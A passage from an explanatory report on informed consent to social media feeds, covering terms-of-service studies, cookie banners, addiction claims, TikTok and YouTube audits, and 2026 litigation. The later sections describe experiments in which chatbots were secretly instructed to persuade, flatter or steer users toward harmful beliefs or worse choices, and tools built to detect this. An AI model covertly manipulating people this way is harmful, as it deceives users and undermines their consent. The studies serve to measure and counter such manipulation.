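| Average time on the policy, among those who opened it | 76 seconds | About 70 seconds |
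| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |

A few slow readers raised the average reading times, so they overstate how long most students spent. Half of the students who opened the privacy policy spent 14 seconds or less on it.

The participants had less at stake than people joining a real network. The older participants thought they were reviewing a site before its launch, and the researchers had told them they could delete their accounts afterwards. Some may also have seen the kidney clause and accepted it as a joke. But people seem to behave much the same way outside experiments. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007, in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms of service.

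In one survey they cite, 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies, but only 22.4% of the older NameDrop group opened the one in front of them. These were different people, and someone who reads a bank's policy may skip a social network's. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people overstate how much they read, perhaps because they remember poorly or think they should have read the policies.

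Not reading the terms can be sensible. A user may correctly assume that the law would stop a company from taking her kidney. She is relying on courts, journalists and other customers to catch outrageous terms. This may be a good reason to click "I agree", but it does not give her the understanding that informed consent requires.

People read somewhat more of a short policy when it is put directly in front of them. In a 2013 experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, nearly 80% of 64 people ticked a box to accept a policy without following the link to it. People who saw the 451-word policy on the page spent close to a minute on it, about half the time an average reader would need.

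### Cookie banners

Cookie banners ask for a decision in a few words, so length is a smaller problem. Researchers can also use them to test whether people can easily refuse. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the banner on a German website in experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Some versions only let visitors dismiss the notice. Others let them accept or decline, or choose among types of cookie or individual companies. Some versions also highlighted "Accept" or ticked boxes in advance.

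Visitors accepted tracking more often when given a yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each type of cookie or each company. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes also had a large effect on their choices. Utz and colleagues estimated that if websites followed the European principle of privacy by default, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies, which let other companies track people.

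*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent banner systems. Only 11.8% met the researchers' minimum reading of European law, which included making it as easy to refuse as to accept. The researchers then tested eight banner designs on 40 people. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing detailed options there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the result fits the much larger German experiments.

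If hiding a button behind one extra click changes so many answers, a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that people agree. The estimate of one in a thousand does not prove that nearly everybody objects either, because many visitors ignore any banner that lets them carry on. Most people seem to choose whatever takes the least effort, which suggests that they have no firm view about cookies or do not think the decision is worth their time.

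Some people also doubt that refusing achieves anything. Hazeem, a 20-year-old whom Ofcom interviewed, said that declining cookies on one website "isn't going to stop my data from going out there". A user who feels this way may fully understand the request and still click "Accept" out of resignation.

### What the clearest notice would leave out

If a company put a 100-word notice on its platform's opening screen and gave "Yes" and "No" equal space, it would avoid most of the problems found in the NameDrop and cookie-banner studies. But it could still disclose only the effects it knew about.

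When the Chinese video platform showed its users reminders to sleep, late-night use went up. If the platform had honestly announced the reminders beforehand, users who read the announcement would have expected to go to bed earlier. Similarly, someone who joined X in the summer of 2023 could have read its published ranking code without learning that the feed might move her opinions to the right, because the experiment that found this was still under way.

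A company could at least admit that it does not know how its feed affects people's opinions, which would be more honest than implying that the feed has no effect.

### "Addicted" users and habitual ones

In Ofcom's 2026 survey, 67% of online adults said they sometimes spent too long on their devices, and 40% said this happened most days. Some people call themselves addicted. If they are, that is a serious reason to doubt that they use a feed voluntarily.

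Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who also studied habitual posting on Facebook, compared this self-diagnosis with symptoms in a survey of 380 American adults who used Instagram. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), a press release from the study's publisher, reports that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, including 5% who agreed substantially. Only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Even if everyone in that 2% also called themselves addicted, about eight in nine self-described addicts did not have that level of symptoms.

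Anderson and Wood think most of the others have a strong habit instead. They suggest people may have learned from the news to call it an addiction. Between November 2021 and November 2024, the phrase "social media addiction" appeared in 4,383 American news articles and "social media habit" in 50. The comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, because a journalist who doesn't think people are addicted is more likely to write "heavy use" than "social media habit".

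In a second study, of 824 adults, the researchers asked some people to think about their Instagram use as an addiction before answering questions about it. These people felt less in control of their use than the others, and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The label may therefore discourage people from simple steps that could change a habit, such as turning off notifications or leaving the phone in another room. But the experiment measured how people felt after a single prompt, not how much control they had. Blaming the platform more may be reasonable if its design contributed to the habit.

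Researchers who defend the diagnosis point out that a person can be addicted without taking a drug. Psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* applies psychologist Mark Griffiths's six criteria: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Someone who needs more and more time on an app, becomes miserable without it and is failing at school because of it has much in common with a compulsive gambler, however current manuals classify her condition.

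Clinicians do see very serious cases, according to Esther Rincón, a psychology researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). These include children who are failing at school and fighting with their families. She praises Anderson and Wood's study and agrees that a habit is not an addiction, but says a habit can become one when a person feels restless or irritable without the app. Patients rarely come to psychology clinics about Instagram addiction. They usually come about something else, such as depression or anxiety, which makes it hard to tell which problem caused the other.

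Neither the main American manual of mental disorders nor the World Health Organization's classification includes social media addiction. Without agreed criteria, researchers use different questionnaires and get very different results. *Social media addiction* cites a review in which estimates ran from 0% to 82% of the people studied, with averages of 5%, 13% or 25% depending on how strictly researchers defined the condition. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* adopts a figure of about 24% while defining the condition as a loss of voluntary control. That would be a surprisingly high share of users to have lost control, and the figure probably includes many who are only dissatisfied with how they spend their time.

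Anderson and Wood's 2% may be too low for other groups. They included people who used Instagram as little as once a month, according to Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*, and the average participant was 44. Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, would like the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30. The figure is also based on about eight people's reports of their own symptoms. Martín-María notes that people with an addiction may take a long time to realise they have a problem, or never realise it. A questionnaire could therefore miss some of the worst cases and count other people who have only read about addiction in the news.

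For most adults, then, saying "I'm addicted" is weak evidence that they cannot refuse a feed. The TikTok experiments also suggest this, since people who felt addicted worked no harder than others for access to the app. But 2% of a hundred million users would still be two million people, and a platform has no good reason to treat their daily visits as consent. Users can also have a complaint without a diagnosis, because someone who regrets an hour of scrolling most evenings may be able to stop but never have agreed to a design that makes stopping harder.

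## Usage records, audits and company documents

Platforms record in detail what they show each user and how long the user watches it. Outsiders see only parts of these records. Some users download their own records and donate them to researchers, and some researchers use automated accounts to see what a feed shows. Lawsuits and leaks have also revealed companies' internal research and messages.

### Records donated by TikTok users

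European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) used this right to collect 9.2 million video recommendations from 347 TikTok users. The users watched about 45% of the videos to the end. They finished videos from accounts they did not follow more often than videos from accounts they did, but gave more likes to the accounts they followed. A ranking system based on completed views would therefore estimate these users' preferences differently from one based on likes.

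Among TikTok users who donated their viewing records, average daily use rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to about 50 minutes after 120 days, while the share of videos they finished stayed level. TikTok may have become better at choosing videos for them, or they may have formed a habit; the records fit either explanation. The researchers recruited only people who still used TikTok, so the records exclude anyone who got bored and left. The typical newcomer's use therefore probably grows less.

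*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimated how much of the feed reflects users' past behaviour. The researchers compared each video with those the user had recently seen and labelled it "exploit" if it matched interests the user had already shown, or "explore" if it did not. A little over half of the videos counted as "exploit", but so did about 20% when the researchers applied the method to randomised data, because some matches happen by chance. After allowing for chance matches, they concluded that TikTok drew on users' known interests for 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos.

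The true share of personalized videos could be lower or higher. During a World Cup, a football clip that TikTok shows to nearly everyone would look personalized in a football fan's feed. A baking video that TikTok chose because similar users enjoyed it would count as exploration if the user had never watched a baking video before. In either case, the user could not have worked out why she was seeing the video, even if she remembered every like and pause.

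Donated records are the best way for people outside the company to find out what real users saw, but they don't include what TikTok would have offered a user who behaved differently, or whether users were glad to have watched.

### Automated accounts

Researchers can control how an automated account behaves. If two accounts differ only in which videos they linger on, a consistent difference between their feeds probably comes from that difference in viewing.

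The *Wall Street Journal* ran the best-known early audit in 2021, using more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. It programmed one of them to linger on videos about sadness and depression. After about 36 minutes of viewing, such videos made up 93% of what TikTok showed the account. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than an account programmed with only one.

Amnesty International published a similar test of TikTok in October 2025, using three accounts registered in France to fictional 13-year-olds. The researchers scrolled by hand and watched sad or mental-health videos to signal interest in them. Within 15 to 20 minutes, mental-health videos made up almost all of each feed, and up to half of them were sad or depressive. Within 45 minutes, two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. The test shows that TikTok's safeguards could fail in this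 way, but three accounts are too few to estimate how often they do.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured more systematically how quickly TikTok adapts to interests, using automated accounts with a range of them. TikTok showed all the accounts many more matching videos, usually within the first 200 videos, though the increase was larger for some interests than for others. As matching videos increased, the accounts saw fewer new subjects.

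Other recent results are much weaker. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) often failed to reproduce earlier audits, partly because both the platform and its videos had changed. In one test, choosing which videos to watch for longer made an account's feed only 1% to 2% less similar to that of a comparison account. Liking videos made a difference only when the likes followed a definite interest. The test accounts used TikTok's website, where likes may have less effect than in the phone app. The paper concludes that a single audit's findings often hold only for a short time.

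A claim that TikTok leads a teenager to depressive videos "within 20 minutes" needs a date and a description of what the account did. The claim describes what the system can do when somebody lingers on every sad video. A real teenager might do that on a bad evening, but most users also stop for jokes and football, so the system has more varied data for its recommendations.

Audits can also test what a platform tells its users. TikTok offers reasons for its video recommendations, and *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes an audit in which many of these reasons were illogical. A user who tapped for an explanation could be misled about what had influenced her feed, and she might be more confident that she understood it than someone who had never looked.

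### YouTube's recommendations and viewers' choices

Critics of YouTube have long argued that it leads people from ordinary political videos to extreme ones. Viewing records alone are not enough to test this, because somebody who watches extreme videos will also get recommendations for them. Researchers need to know what the same person would have watched if she had followed the recommendations instead of choosing for herself.

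In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated how YouTube's recommendations affect how partisan people's viewing is. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. One account continued to watch exactly what the person had watched. Others stopped copying the person partway through and picked videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. If the recommendations were pulling people towards partisan videos, the accounts that followed the recommendations should have watched more partisan videos than the person did.

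"Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots" compared real users' viewing with that of bots that started from the same viewing histories but then followed only YouTube's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for users who watched the most partisan material. When an account with a very partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video became moderate after about 30 videos. For these users, choice explained more of the partisan viewing than the algorithm did.

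A study of 1,181 Americans, published by Annie Chen and colleagues in 2023, found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such channels.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views. The experiments were too short to test for changes that build up over years.

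These studies are good evidence against the idea that YouTube regularly leads unsuspecting viewers into extreme politics. They are weaker evidence that viewers' preferences formed independently of recommendations, because the automated accounts inherited each person's history, which earlier recommendations may have helped to form. In the 2023 experiment on X, the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, and those accounts later looked like the users' own choices. The YouTube results may not apply to TikTok, where the app starts each video and the user mostly decides how soon to leave it.

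### What companies knew about compulsive use

Internal documents can show what a company measured, what it concluded and whom it told. Outsiders rarely see the full documents. Lawyers and leakers choose the passages that help their case, and companies usually reply that the quotations are out of context.

In November 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing leaked documents, that about one in eight Facebook users had told the company's researchers that their compulsive social media use affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Facebook replied that such problems are not the same as addiction. Two years earlier, its researchers had published an estimate of 3.1% from a survey of 20,000 American users, but they counted only people who reported both serious harm to their lives and trouble controlling their use.

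The published study, by Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, also matched people's answers to their activity. Those who felt they had a problem spent more time on Facebook, especially at night. They spent a smaller share of that time on the feed and a larger share looking at profiles, and they sent more messages. Some compulsive use may therefore have little to do with ranking.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings describing Project Mercury, an unpublished Meta study from 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. According to the filings, Meta ended the work and attributed the results to negative news coverage of the company, though some staff thought they were valid. Meta said the method was flawed. The objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel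 better. But Meta could still have run a better study or published this one with a warning.

In the same litigation, the plaintiffs quoted a Meta researcher who wrote that "IG [Instagram] is a drug" and a colleague who replied, "We're basically pushers." The exchange suggests that some staff were uneasy about the product, but it was a partly joking chat between colleagues who had not measured anything.

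A figure from TikTok's documents needs similar care. In 2024 Kentucky's lawyers failed to black out parts of their complaint against the company properly, and National Public Radio reported what reporters could read. TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after 260 videos. The state's lawyers added that videos can be as short as eight seconds, so that a user could become addicted in under 35 minutes:

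260 videos × 8 seconds = 2,080 seconds ≈ 35 minutes

The state calculated the 35-minute figure from TikTok's number of videos, assuming that every video was close to the minimum length and treating a habit as an addiction. The complaint also quoted internal research that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects". A correlation does not show which came first. TikTok said the complaint had cherry-picked misleading quotations and used outdated documents.

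This evidence matters for consent, though it doesn't prove that feeds take away people's control. If a company has asked its users about compulsive use and many have reported it, the company can't claim ignorance when it doesn't tell new users.

### The American trials of 2026

Many of these documents became public because thousands of families, schools and states sued the platforms, alleging that the companies had designed them to addict children. A Los Angeles jury decided the first individual case on 25 March 2026. It concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the award as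 $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too. A second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenagers, ended in settlements before a verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both teenagers by 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

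The New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the two phases of the state's case against Meta. From February to 24 March, a jury heard claims under the state's consumer-protection law. It found 75,000 violations, and at the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a trial without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole.

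ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ruled on 6 August that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its apps for longer. The judge also found that these features contributed to depression, anxiety and self-harm. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

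He also ordered warnings, hidden like counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. But he left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations alone. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) gives his reason, that Meta's competitors use the same features and restricting only Meta would harm it. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal. (A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October came from a different dispute, over privacy and hate speech.)

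One judge in Oakland, California, is hearing the federal cases, which number more than 3,000 according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The companies asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to stop the cases under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. On 10 August the court dismissed the appeal because it came too early. MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Section 230 offers "a defense to liability" and not immunity from being sued. The companies therefore could not appeal until the trial court had finished. The suits can go ahead, but the court did not decide whether Section 230 defeats them.

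Four of the states went to trial against Meta the following week, and on 26 August the company settled with nearly every state. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to add default time limits for teenagers, subject to the court's approval. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a slightly lower total. New Mexico, which had already won its own case, was not part of the deal, and Florida's attorney general rejected it as too weak.

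### What a negligence verdict can establish

The jury in the Los Angeles case had to decide whether the companies had been careless, and whether it was more likely than not that their carelessness was a substantial factor in one woman's harm. A substantial factor need not be the main one. A juror could have voted for Kaley while believing that feeds work through habit, craving, fear of missing out or upsetting videos, so the verdict does not prove that feeds are addictive.

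The verdict also concerned whole products. Kaley used apps that combined notifications, autoplay, likes and personalised ranking, and nobody can test how her childhood would have gone without one of those features. Her lawyers did not have to show how much each contributed. She was also not a typical user, because the court picked her case as a test from among those of people who say they have been badly harmed.

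Unlike a jury, Judge Biedscheid gave written reasons, but his legal question also required him to decide little about causes. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that Meta could be responsible for contributing to a mental-health crisis that had many other causes. He could reach that conclusion without deciding how the contribution works in a teenager's mind.

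Other courts have reached different results about nearly the same products. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive four school districts' claims, agreeing with the trial court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance. These decisions depended on who could sue and for what, as well as on the facts, because the apps had the same effects on children whoever sued. The settlements are even weaker evidence, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial it expects to win.

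The trials have some bearing on consent, because the Los Angeles jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers. That nearly amounts to finding that they did not make the disclosure that informed consent requires. Meta disputes the finding and says that teenagers' mental health cannot be linked to a single app. Even if the finding survives on appeal, it concerned a child. An adult given such a warning might have understood it and kept using the apps.

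### Whether the cases concern design or speech

The plaintiffs avoided suing over what users had posted. According to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state deliberately sued Meta over how it designed and ran its products, rather than as a publisher. Critics think this distinction is false. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked on it, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. He concludes that the harm comes from the content, so lawsuits over design are really lawsuits over speech.

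He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that a platform's design choices are editorial decisions about how to present other people's material. Every search engine ranks results and every forum sorts posts. If all such decisions can lead to lawsuits, small sites that cannot afford a trial may remove anything risky. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) makes a similar objection to the August decision. She argues that even a service that would eventually win under Section 230 must now pay for a longer legal fight, which gives it a reason to take down users' posts.

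The paint-drying example shows that a feed needs interesting content to hold anyone, but the feed's design may still add to its hold. Similarly, a bar's closing time affects how much people drink, even though nobody would drink too much there if it served only water. Researchers could measure the effect of autoplay by switching it off and keeping the videos the same.

Masnick and Goldman have a stronger case on ranking than on autoplay. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video is, and a company could remove it without hiding any posts. A ranking system determines which posts people see, so a court that held a company liable for showing sad videos to a sad teenager would also have to judge the videos' content. This makes ranking, the feature that matters most for hidden influence, the hardest to treat as mere design. The Ninth Circuit left open whether it can be treated that way,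 and Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the appeals from the March verdicts will probably centre on this question.

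## Trials of warnings, controls and limits

Courts can order warnings and time limits, as the New Mexico judge did, without knowing whether they work. Researchers and the companies have tested several such measures. For some, a user only has to read a sentence, while for others she has to change her settings or stop scrolling.

### Naming the source and naming the intent

Since 2 August 2026, European law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In the last week of July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing that they are talking to an AI makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

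Researchers asked 1,500 British adults for their opinion on one of 60 policy issues, had them chat with a bot that argued for one side, and then asked again. The chatbot wrote its own arguments, whereas a feed selects other people's. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants in all three groups knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, but the groups saw different notices.

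| Notice | People | Average move towards the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

Nearly 98% of the people shown the AI label remembered it afterwards. But the label gave people information they already had, since at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one, though they hadn't.

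The third group learned from a notice which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had been instructed to hide its aim. They could then treat its facts as arguments for one side. They argued back more than people who saw only the label and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were not detectably angrier. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookselling experiment, which had little effect, did not explain the chatbot's aim in this way.

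The notice told people several things, and the chatbot's instruction to conceal its aim may have mattered most. A notice saying only that the chatbot supports the policy might have less effect. People might also stop reading a notice they see every day. And halving the persuasion is not always a benefit, because some people may have dismissed true facts. But someone who shifts six points while knowing what the chatbot is trying to do has much more plausibly agreed to the influence than someone who doesn't know.

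People who saw the instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and wanted heavier penalties for it. Few campaigns are likely to volunteer such a notice unless they have to, because they would lose both persuasive power and goodwill.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not extend their results to feeds. A notice that software chose the posts would resemble their AI label, and most British users say they already know that software does this. A notice closer to the statement of intent would tell users that a post comes first because the platform expects them to reply to it, but would still leave out the aims of whoever wrote the post.

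### A chatbot that reads the body

Disclosure can also change what people think of a persuader without clearly changing how much it influences them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and adapted its tone to them. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

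Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it used their bodily signals and 2.33 when it did not. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Over the whole study, people also moved towards the chatbot's position more often when it used the signals (25 of 47 conversations) than when it did not (12 of 46), but this difference did not clearly change after the disclosure.

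The study has a serious design flaw, because the disclosure always came halfway through. The researchers could not make people forget it, so they put the two uninformed conversations first. By the third conversation, people may have been tired or used to the chatbot, and either could have lowered their ratings. A second group who never learned about the signals would have helped separate these effects from the effect of disclosure. With only 24 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of disclosure on attitudes.

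It is also unclear why the signals made the chatbot more persuasive. When it received them, it was also instructed to guess the person's state and adapt. It also asked fewer questions, with about 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals. It may have persuaded people by sounding more certain rather than by reading their moods correctly.

The more important problem for consent is that the disclosure was general. People learned that the chatbot could read their pulse, but not which replies it had changed in response. In one of the two later conversations, the chatbot received no signals, although people believed it did. Similarly, users who are told that a feed learns from their pauses can't tell which videos it showed them because of a pause.

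### Help with detecting manipulation

Two trials in 2026 tested software that watches a conversation and points out manipulation as it happens. Both used chatbots that write their own replies.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had been secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging somebody who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants had a tool called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and people could click a tag to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

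People moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the tool, and 3.3 points with it. With the tool, they also recognised more of what was happening, rating the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot. They went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

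However, DISARM displayed the tactic that the chatbot had recorded before writing each reply, so it did not have to detect anything. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs. The trial is therefore good evidence that accurate explanations help, but not that anyone outside the company could supply them. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial could not show whether such warnings would make people distrust an honest one.

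*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that detects manipulation from the text of a chat. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or describing one hotel warmly and its rival in one flat sentence. Some participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked when the tool detected manipulation. Others read a briefing beforehand.

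| Help | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Barking dog, with a warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Barking dog, with a warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect. Half of the group without help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of the group that received the dismissable warning.

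None of the tools detectably improved recognition. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the ten, and the median number of flags was zero in every group. People with the dog may have seen no point in flagging messages it had already barked at, but they also reported no more manipulation than the other groups when the researchers asked them afterwards. Perhaps the bark made them pause and compare the hotels without working out what the chatbot had done.

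Each group had only 30 people, so the trial does not show that requiring a written answer makes a warning worse. In the group given warnings they could dismiss, the software raised an average of four alerts per person at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from general wariness of the chatbot.

Recognition and resistance matter for different reasons. Someone who books the better hotel because a dog barked has avoided a bad deal, which may satisfy a regulator who wants to prevent harm. But she understands the influence no better than before, and informed consent requires that understanding. A similar tool for feeds would have less information, because the text of a post does not reveal why the system ranked it first. The platform has the predictions and weights, so it could supply the kind of inside information DISARM relied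 on.

### "Not interested" buttons

Controls require more of users, who have to know what they want to change and find the right button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested YouTube's buttons with simulated users in August 2022. Each one watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly tried one way to remove recommendations for similar videos. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of these recommendations from the homepage. Neither watching the videos nor pressing the button had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

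Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports much worse results from an experiment with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos, and the extension sent each rejection to YouTube in one of several ways. The study counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video the person had rejected. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of bad recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" did best, at 43%. One volunteer rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. Over the following months, YouTube recommended the grandmother again, along with videos about a man who drank 50 beers a day and a dad who drank a lava lamp.

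The studies measured different things, so both can be right. The simulated users repeatedly rejected one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. The button seems to work for people who use it persistently and avoid what they have rejected, which is hard for those who struggle to resist the videos.

Nearly half of the YouTube users in the survey by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, did not know about the button. Most of those who did know about it said they had used it, and rated it as modestly effective.

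Company records suggest much lower use on Instagram. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects figures from court filings in the American cases. According to one, 0.029% of users, or about three in 10,000, pressed Instagram's "Not Interested" button between November 2023 and April 2024. Most of the filings come from the plaintiffs' side, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. But the gap between 0.029% and what YouTube users reported is so large that differences between the platforms are unlikely to explain all of it.

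TikTok reported that 2.6 million people in the European Union had filtered out words or hashtags by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg point out that this number alone is not enough to tell whether the filter works, because these people may have got the feed they wanted or may have had to keep correcting a feed they disliked.

### Feeds that follow stated wishes

A button lets a user reject a video but not say what she would rather see, so some researchers have built tools on the social network Bluesky that turn written instructions into a feed. People often find it hard to write good instructions. For example, someone who asks for "less politics" may not have considered whether that includes a friend's post about a school closure.

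*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interactive interview that helps people find such gaps. Participants preferred feeds based on these interviews to feeds based on descriptions they had written themselves. This shows that people benefit from help in saying what they want, but not that they prefer such a feed to an ordinary ranked one or would still use it after a month.

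*PILOT* (2025), which describes another such system, found that people used quick reactions to steer the feed while browsing, and rules or written instructions when they had something definite in mind. More powerful controls did not always take more effort, but people had to be able to see what the system had recorded about them and check that the controls had worked. This suggests that control depends partly on understanding, because users who cannot tell what their last instruction did will have trouble improving the next one.

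### Feeds without profiling

European law also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning inferring a person's traits or interests from data about their behaviour. The European Commission describes this as a way to opt out of personalised recommendations.

Digital-rights groups say platforms make the choice hard to use. In April 2025, the German organisation GFF (2025) and three other groups complained that Meta had made the option counter-intuitive on Facebook and Instagram and prevented users from setting it as the default. EDRi (2026), a European association of such groups, made a similar complaint about YouTube in March 2026. These are allegations by campaigners, but a choice that users must repeat each time they open an app would be weaker than one the app remembers.

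Reliable figures on how many people use these feeds are scarce. The risk reports that Meta and TikTok file under the same law describe many user controls but give little data on how well they work. The best clue comes from the 2023 experiment on X, in which about a quarter of the American participants were already using the chronological feed, though they had volunteered for a study of X and may not be typical. Fewer people would presumably use the option on a platform that hides it, so low use there would be poor evidence that people prefer the ranked feed.

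### Absorbed scrolling

All of these controls require users to notice that they want something different, but people sometimes scroll without noticing much at all. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read*, Baughan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied normative dissociation, a state of complete absorption in which people are less aware of themselves and less in control of what they are doing. This is an ordinary experience that people can also have while reading a novel or driving a familiar road.

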